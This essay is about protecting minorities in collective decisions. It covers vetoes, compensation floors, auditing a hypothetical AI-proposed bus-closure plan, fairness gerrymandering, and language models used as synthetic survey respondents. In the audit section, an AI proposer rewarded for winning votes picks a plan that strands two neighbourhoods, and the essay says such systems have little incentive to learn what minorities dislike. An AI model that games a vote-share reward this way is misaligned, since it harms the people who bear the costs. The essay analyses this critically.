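These rules differ in how much power they give a small group to block a policy. Uniform treatment gives nobody a veto. A floor entitles the losers to compensation, which is expensive if many people lose a little, but the policy can still go ahead if the winners gain enough to pay. Maximin and the Polis score give small groups more power. Under maximin, one person with a bad outcome can decide the result, and under the Polis score, a group with 5% of the voters has as much power as a group with 95%.

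A proportional veto limits this power to a group's share of the voters. Moulin showed that a larger veto risks blocking every option. Even so, the result can be absurd. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which nearly everybody approves of nearly every option, yet nobody approves of the only one that survives the veto. This can happen because the standard veto uses only rankings, so people can help block an option they find acceptable because they like others more.

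In *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026), Dong and colleagues suggest two changes. Voters can't help block an option they approve of, and a group's blocking power depends on how many other people approve of the option. A minority can then stop a policy it finds unacceptable if that policy has modest support, but has less power over one that almost everyone else accepts. On five datasets, including political elections and moral dilemmas, they found that rules without minority protection in theory also failed to protect minorities in practice. Designers can use the method to adjust the balance between majority power and minority protection, but choosing that balance is still a political decision.

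It can also be unclear what most people want. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) gives an example with five voters and three yes-or-no questions. Three of the voters each want a yes on a different question and a no on the other two. The remaining two want a yes on everything. Yes wins every question by 3 to 2, but the first three voters disagree with two-thirds of the all-yes package and would vote it down. The paper also proves that some package always survives such a vote while agreeing with the majority on more than half of the questions. So when a minority seems to be blocking what most people want, the proposer may only have put together a bad package.

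Two of the constraints, the veto and the floor, work better together for decisions like choosing a flight path. If there are 250 possible routes, a group with 1% of the voters that agrees on its ranking can veto the two routes it likes least. The city still gets its airport, but planes still have to fly over some residents. A floor would then require the rest of the city to pay the people who live under the chosen route.

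## How could an auditor tell that a proposal loads its costs on a minority?

Every constraint leaves something out, so somebody independent should also examine each finished proposal. The vote count won't tell an auditor much, because a proposal can win by a landslide and still ruin the few people who voted against it. She could work through four steps instead:

1. List everyone who gains or loses compared with the fallback, and by how much.
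2. Measure how heavily the losses fall on a few people.
3. Look for traits that the losers share.
4. Compare the proposal with many other feasible policies that reach the same goal.

### An audit of bus closures

Suppose a town has ten neighbourhoods, each with 100 residents and two bus routes, and can't afford to run all 20 routes. The fallback is to keep them all and charge every resident 10 coins a year, which raises 10,000 coins. An AI system proposes to save that amount instead by closing both routes in two of the neighbourhoods. The auditor estimates that losing one of two routes costs a resident the equivalent of 4 coins in inconvenience, while losing both costs 60, because some people can no longer get to work.

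In the first step, the auditor finds that 800 residents each gain the 10 coins they would have paid. The other 200 also avoid the charge but lose their buses, which leaves each of them 50 coins worse off than under the fallback. The proposal passes 800 to 200. The auditor's list should also include people without a vote, such as children and commuters from the next town.

The losses add up to 10,000 coins, and the hardest-hit tenth of the town bears half of them. If all 1,000 residents had lost 10 coins each, the total would be the same, but any tenth of the town would bear only a tenth of it. The auditor has to report the size of the losses as well as their concentration, since a loss of one coin by one person is as concentrated as possible but hardly matters.

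Next, she looks for what the 200 who lose their buses have in common besides their address. Suppose renters over 65 make up 15% of the town but 60% of the losers. That may be a sign of discrimination, or it may have a simpler explanation, such as cheap flats near the end of the line. If she finds no shared trait, the proposal may still load its costs on a minority, because the same 200 people lose their buses.

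Keeping the lists from earlier audits also helps. If ten successive proposals each hurt a random fifth of the town, only about six of the 1,000 residents should lose six times or more. If 150 have, chance is a poor explanation, even if each proposal looked tolerable by itself.

For the last step, there are 4,845 ways to close four of the 20 routes, few enough for a computer to check them all.

| Neighbourhoods that lose both routes | Number of plans | Residents below the fallback | Total gain over the fallback | Vote against the fallback |
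|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360 | 0 | 8,400 | 1,000 to 0 |
| One | 1,440 | 100 | 3,200 | 900 to 100 |
| Two | 45 | 200 | −2,000 | 800 to 200 |

The system's plan is among the 45 plans (0.9% of the total) that concentrate costs the most. More than two-thirds of all plans save the same amount and leave nobody below the fallback, so the system could have met its goal without putting anyone below it.

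This doesn't prove that the system singled out those neighbourhoods. Every plan beats the fallback, so a system trained with a reward for winning would have earned the same reward for any of them. But if the alternative on the ballot closes one route in each of four other neighbourhoods, the system's plan wins 400 to 200, because residents of those four would rather keep both their routes. The other 400 residents are indifferent.

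The verdict depends on which policies are in the ensemble. If each neighbourhood had only one route, closing any four would leave 400 people without a bus, and the harm would look unavoidable. Running all the buses less often might save as much and strand nobody, but an ensemble of closures wouldn't include that option. *Mathematical Analysis of Redistricting in Utah* (2021) similarly warns that a map may be an outlier because it is a gerrymander, or because the people who drew it followed different rules from the people who built the ensemble.

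An auditor needs to examine the goal with the same care, as the *Callais* decision showed. If the town could redefine its goal as saving 10,000 coins without affecting the other eight neighbourhoods, only the system's plan would meet it.

### Comparing policies other than maps

Outside redistricting, using a neutral ensemble to spot unfair policies is still a proposal. The nearest real case is probably the American system for allocating donated organs, where committees set the rules that rank patients on the waiting list. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes a program that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds, down from more than six hours. The team could simulate thousands of policies, and committee members explored the results on an interactive website. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (2023) describes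 similar work on the points that decide who gets a lung.

Both teams used the simulations to design a policy, but an auditor would use them to judge a policy that someone else wrote. Organ allocation is also an unusually easy case, because every candidate policy is a points formula and researchers already had a simulator that the national transplant network used. An auditor of a proposed tax law would have no agreed list of alternatives to compare it with.

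Under American discrimination law, courts already compare a decision with its alternatives. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains the disparate impact doctrine, which lets people challenge a practice, such as a lender's credit model, that burdens a protected group more than others. If the lender replies that the model serves a legitimate business purpose, the challengers can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve that purpose equally well and harm the group less.

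Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate but affect groups differently. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports an argument that companies should therefore have to search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one, instead of waiting for someone else to find it. Governments could require the same of an AI proposer, which has usually compared thousands of drafts and could hand them over. However, the legal doctrine protects only listed groups, and the people in the two stranded neighbourhoods may not belong to one.

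### Fairness gerrymandering

Most fairness tests check one trait at a time, which can miss harm to people who share a combination of traits. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose half the population is Black and half is white, each group is half men and half women, and a program approves all Black men and white women but no one else. Approval rates are then equal across race and across sex, even though the program rejects every Black woman and every white man.

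| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A program could approve half of each race and half of each sex, and so pass a fairness test on either trait, while rejecting every Black woman and every white man. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It needn't be deliberate, since they found similar violations when they applied ordinary machine learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common methods for making programs fair often passed tests on single traits but failed on combinations of them.

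The number of groups an auditor has to check grows quickly when attributes are combined. For each yes-or-no attribute, a group can include only people with a yes, only people with a no, or both. Ten attributes therefore give 3^10 = 59,049 possible groups, counting the whole population as one, and twenty give about 3.5 billion.

Kearns and colleagues treat the audit as a prediction problem, so the auditor doesn't have to check each group separately. To apply their method to a policy, the auditor would label each person by whether the proposal leaves them worse off than the fallback would. The auditor would then train an ordinary learning algorithm to predict that label from the protected attributes. If its predictions beat chance on people it wasn't trained on, the rule it has learned describes a group that bears more than its share of the losses.

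Checking a dataset for mistreated groups is provably as hard as weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no available rule predicts perfectly. Computer scientists don't expect any fast method to succeed on every dataset, even if the groups are simple combinations of traits. In practice, standard methods such as logistic regression often do well on such problems, so they often find the mistreated groups too.

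The same idea can be used to train a fairer program. An "Auditor" algorithm finds the group that the current program treats worst, and a "Learner" algorithm adjusts the program to account for all the groups found so far. These two steps repeat many times. On data about crime in American communities, with 18 protected attributes, the trained program had roughly equal false positive rates across a very large class of groups and still made useful predictions.

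Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. Huang and Juba, with a colleague at Columbia University, studied data that follow a bell curve, for which researchers already had fast learning methods. They found that auditing is still hard, under standard assumptions from cryptography, if the groups can be any set of people whose weighted score passes a cut-off. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends that result, but notes that researchers have made much more progress where auditors can list all the groups. A computer can easily check a list of 59,049 groups.

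Other researchers look for groups that people can understand. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) searches for combinations such as white women over 60, which are more useful to an official than a weighted score of 18 attributes.

A search through thousands of groups also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, an auditor who tested all 59,049 groups would expect about 2,950 to fail by chance. If she defines groups after seeing the results, she can always find one that the policy treats terribly by grouping together the people who lose from it. She should choose the attributes that define the groups before she sees the results, and confirm any finding on people she left out of the search.

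### Groups too small to measure

An auditor with tax records can calculate the effect of a tax on every taxpayer. For opinions and for losses that nobody records, she usually needs a survey. A survey of 1,000 people includes about 20 from a group that makes up 2% of the population. If half the group approves of a policy, the standard error of its measured approval rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5/20) ≈ 0.11

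or 11 percentage points, so the survey could easily put the group's approval anywhere from 28% to 72%. To bring the standard error down to 3 points, she would need about 280 members of the group. That takes a survey of about 14,000 people, or one that deliberately recruits more of them.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how large a disparity must be for an auditor to detect it. The table gives a similar calculation for a policy that harms 10% of the whole population.

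| Members of the group in the survey | Number harmed before a 5% test detects a disparity | Share of those members |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20 | 5 | 25% |
| 200 | 28 | 14% |

If the auditor applies the simplest correction for testing 59,049 groups, the number for a group of 20 rises from 5 to 11. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the general problem that, as groups get smaller, the uncertainty about a disparity becomes larger than the disparity itself. The auditor can then miss a real harm, and so should report "too few people to tell" separately from "no disparity found".

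Some methods give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues multiply the gap between a group and the population by the group's share of the population. A 50-point gap for 2% of the population therefore counts the same as a 2-point gap for half of it. This keeps the estimates reliable, but it works poorly for finding a small minority that bears a heavy loss.

Multilevel regression and post-stratification is a better remedy for surveys. It estimates a small group's opinions partly from larger groups that share its traits. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found evidence for this method in 15 waves of Pew Research Center's American survey panel, where a single wave might include only about 30 Black Republicans. The opinions of people with two traits differed from the average by roughly the sum of the two traits' separate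 effects.

A group's losses from a policy may not be the sum of the separate effects of its members' traits. In Kearns and colleagues' example, neither race nor sex affects approval by itself, so a method that only adds their effects would estimate a 50% approval rate for Black women when the true rate is zero.

### Can language models stand in for minority respondents?

When members of a group are hard to find, an auditor can ask a language model to answer as they would. Companies already sell panels of these synthetic respondents, and Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, describes simulated focus groups for political campaigns. González-Bustamante and Verelst (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, found that simulated Chileans matched a national survey with over 90% accuracy on questions about trust, although accuracy varied widely between questions.

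Recent results for minorities are much less encouraging. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested three leading models against ten American and Canadian surveys. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were also less accurate for racial and ethnic minorities and for people with less education, lower incomes or no work than for other groups. Pew created "digital twins" of its panelists by giving a model their profiles and earlier answers. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports that the twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

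According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the polling company Verasight reported in 2025 that synthetic samples had average errors of about 8 points for the main demographic groups, up to 15 for groups such as Black respondents, and even more for smaller groups. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the result. Some of the error for the smallest groups may also come from the human answers, since a national survey includes very few of their members.

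Studies disagree about whether models that simulate people's answers exaggerate or understate the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, found that models exaggerate them by a factor of two to four. People's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, gave models each person's record and eight earlier answers, and found the opposite. The typical model missed 55% of the real differences between groups, and the differences it produced were about a fifth of the real size.

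For example, Black respondents were 20 percentage points less likely than white respondents to think the government shouldn't prioritise reducing economic inequality. Seven of 11 models estimated a gap of no more than 5 points. A simple statistical model, fitted to other people's answers to the same question, estimated 17 points, and across all questions it missed only 19% of real differences.

The kind of question and the kind of group probably explain much of the disagreement. Ratto found that models exaggerate differences on some topics and shrink them on others. In Wang and colleagues' study, models reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. They did worst on religion and ethnic origin.

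Models also have trouble combining traits. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos described people by two traits, one trait alone explained the models' errors better than both together in 75% to 82% of cases. The models dropped race and religion more often than real opinions justified, and in one model the researchers examined closely, this mostly affected minority identities. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 combined traits no better than older models, although GPT-5.5 was more accurate overall. Rare combinations such as Black Republicans were no harder to simulate than common ones, after the researchers allowed for noise in the small human samples.

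A proposer that trains on simulated voters inherits these errors. Suppose a minority makes up a fifth of voters, and a plan has the support of 60% of the majority but only 10% of the minority. The plan would get 50% of the vote. If the simulation puts minority support at 50%, shrinking the gap between the groups from 50 points to 10, the predicted vote is 58%. That leaves little incentive to find out what the minority dislikes. Exaggerating the gap can hurt the minority too, because a reward based on vote share gives little incentive to help people who seem almost certain to vote no.

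An auditor who questions the same simulated voters will miss the same objections. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) warns that fairness audits of this kind can certify a biased system as unbiased. She should at least test the simulated voters on questions that real people have already answered.

Wang and colleagues suggest another check: giving each simulated person a stranger's demographic record and seeing whether the model's answers follow that record or the person's own earlier answers. In their data, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own investments such as stocks than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. After the swap, the gap in the model's answers was 51 points when people were grouped by their borrowed incomes, but only 2 points when they were grouped by their real ones. The model was relying on the demographic record and learning almost nothing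 from the person's earlier answers.

### A burden or a sacrifice?

Even a perfect measurement of gains and losses can't show whether a loss is unjust. A pollution tax falls on a minority, often a small one. Suppose one of the nine citizens has a workshop that earns him 8 coins, while its smoke costs each of the other eight one coin. The eight vote to tax the smoke at 8 coins and split the revenue among themselves. Whether he pays the tax or shuts the workshop, he ends up 8 coins worse off, and each of the others gains one.

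The gains, losses and votes are the same as when eight citizens simply take 8 coins from the ninth, so the audit would flag both policies. The policies differ because the workshop owner was imposing a cost on his neighbours, and the fallback let him continue.

An auditor can check whether a burden fits its justification. If the smoke does 8 coins of damage and the tax is 40, preventing pollution doesn't justify the other 32. If four of the eight voters have equally smoky stoves that the tax exempts, the tax looks more like a way to take one person's money. She can also look for policies that would cut the smoke by the same amount but cost the taxed person less, such as subsidizing a filter.

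These checks still depend on a view about who owes what to whom. Some people would judge the tax differently if the workshop had been there before the houses. Others would say that a person who has always burned coal to keep warm deserves help to stop, even if he has no right to continue. Economists can estimate the damage from the smoke, but they can't tell from that estimate who should pay.

Deciding which groups to check is also partly a moral choice. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of a survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. That makes 2,520 combinations, and no formula determines where to stop dividing people or which combinations matter morally. Some groups will be too small in the sample for an auditor to measure, but that doesn't make them matter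 less.

The auditor's estimates contain judgments too. In the bus example, the result depends on her figure of 60 coins for losing both routes. If the true cost were 10, the 200 residents would break even and the proposal would sacrifice nobody. The residents know better than she does what the buses are worth to them, but they have a reason to exaggerate it, and the other 800 have a reason to understate it.
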